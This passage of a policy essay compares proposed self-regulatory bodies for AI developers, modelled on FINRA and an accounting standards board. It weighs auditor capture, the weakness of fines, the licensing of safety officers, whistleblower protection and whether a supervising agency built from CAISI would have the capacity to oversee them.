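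An AI board on Gadinis's model would be harder for one president to control than Thomas's organisation. The president could not remove members of Thomas's board, but the agency above it could reject its rules, budget and new members. Governments' only power over Gadinis's board would be a shared veto on appointments.

But the accounting board cannot punish a company. Its standards matter because governments require companies to follow them, and an AI board would need the same backing. The SEC also forced the reform of 2001 by withholding something the accountants wanted. An AI standard would be harder to write because researchers still disagree about how to test whether a model is dangerous, whereas accountants were codifying an established practice. The first AI standard would probably specify procedures, which would leave the same gap as the Illinois audit.

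Auditors paid by the companies they check are another weakness. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl points to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid them to grade packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a grade could go to a more compliant agency. Scholl is criticizing a plan for competing private verifiers, but the objection also applies to Gadinis's auditors unless somebody else assigns and pays them. Thomas's body would avoid the problem by using its own examiners.

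### Capture by a dozen members

FINRA's 3,200 members include many small firms, whereas an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence. Thomas originally proposed giving every developer a seat on the board. In the July version, developers would elect a smaller group of industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

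Thomas's method of choosing the independents undermines this protection. A candidate would need majority support from the industry governors as well as from the sitting independents. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but the companies could use this rule to keep out anyone they expected to be strict.

Critics accuse FINRA of leniency towards large firms. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, as saying that some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 that qualified.

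Fines would mean even less to AI developers. FINRA's income from fines and some smaller items was $77.6 million in 2025, and Anthropic took in that much about every ten hours in the third quarter of 2026. The body could in theory expel a developer, but it would probably hesitate to expel OpenAI because that would cut off a huge number of customers, so suspending one model is a more believable threat.

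Most of FINRA's bans fall on individuals, and Thomas suggests a similar approach for AI. The industry body could license the safety officers who sign off a developer's evaluations, which would give them a professional reason to refuse a bad evaluation. But the penalty would fall on the safety officer, while the pressure to release might come from the chief executive, as Boeing's delegates found.

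FINRA's best-known failure is Bernard Madoff, whose firm was a registered broker and who ran a huge investment fraud until 2008. FINRA later set up an office for whistleblowers. Thomas argues that a fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers but not among a dozen AI developers. That is true of the companies, but an examiner would be looking for a bad test result or an unreleased model inside one of them. *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026), a follow-up from October, notes that in scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew long before outsiders did. The AI body would need whistleblowers as much as FINRA does, and Thomas's April article calls for strong protections for them.

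### The agency above the body

Thomas's supervisor would approve the rules and budget, hear appeals, decide which companies must join, and punish the industry body if it neglected its duties. If the companies were slow to write a rule, the supervisor could set a deadline and, once it passed, impose its own. Thomas relies on that threat to keep the body working, but the threat is credible only if the supervisor has staff who could write a good rule.

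Finding such an agency is difficult. The SEC knows how to supervise self-regulatory organisations but could not judge a test for biological weapons. Setting up a new agency could take years. Thomas would therefore build the supervisor from the part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that tests models.

The centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but officials largely ignored its evaluations when deciding to block Fable. The safety documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American centre.

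FINRA's public supervisor, the SEC, has a larger budget than FINRA, though it also has many other duties. If the AI body spent $100 million a year, even a supervisor with a quarter of that budget would need $25 million, two and a half times the centre's present budget. The government could easily afford that, but the money would go to an agency whose head the president can dismiss. In April the White House pushed out one of the centre's directors, Collin Burns, after four days.
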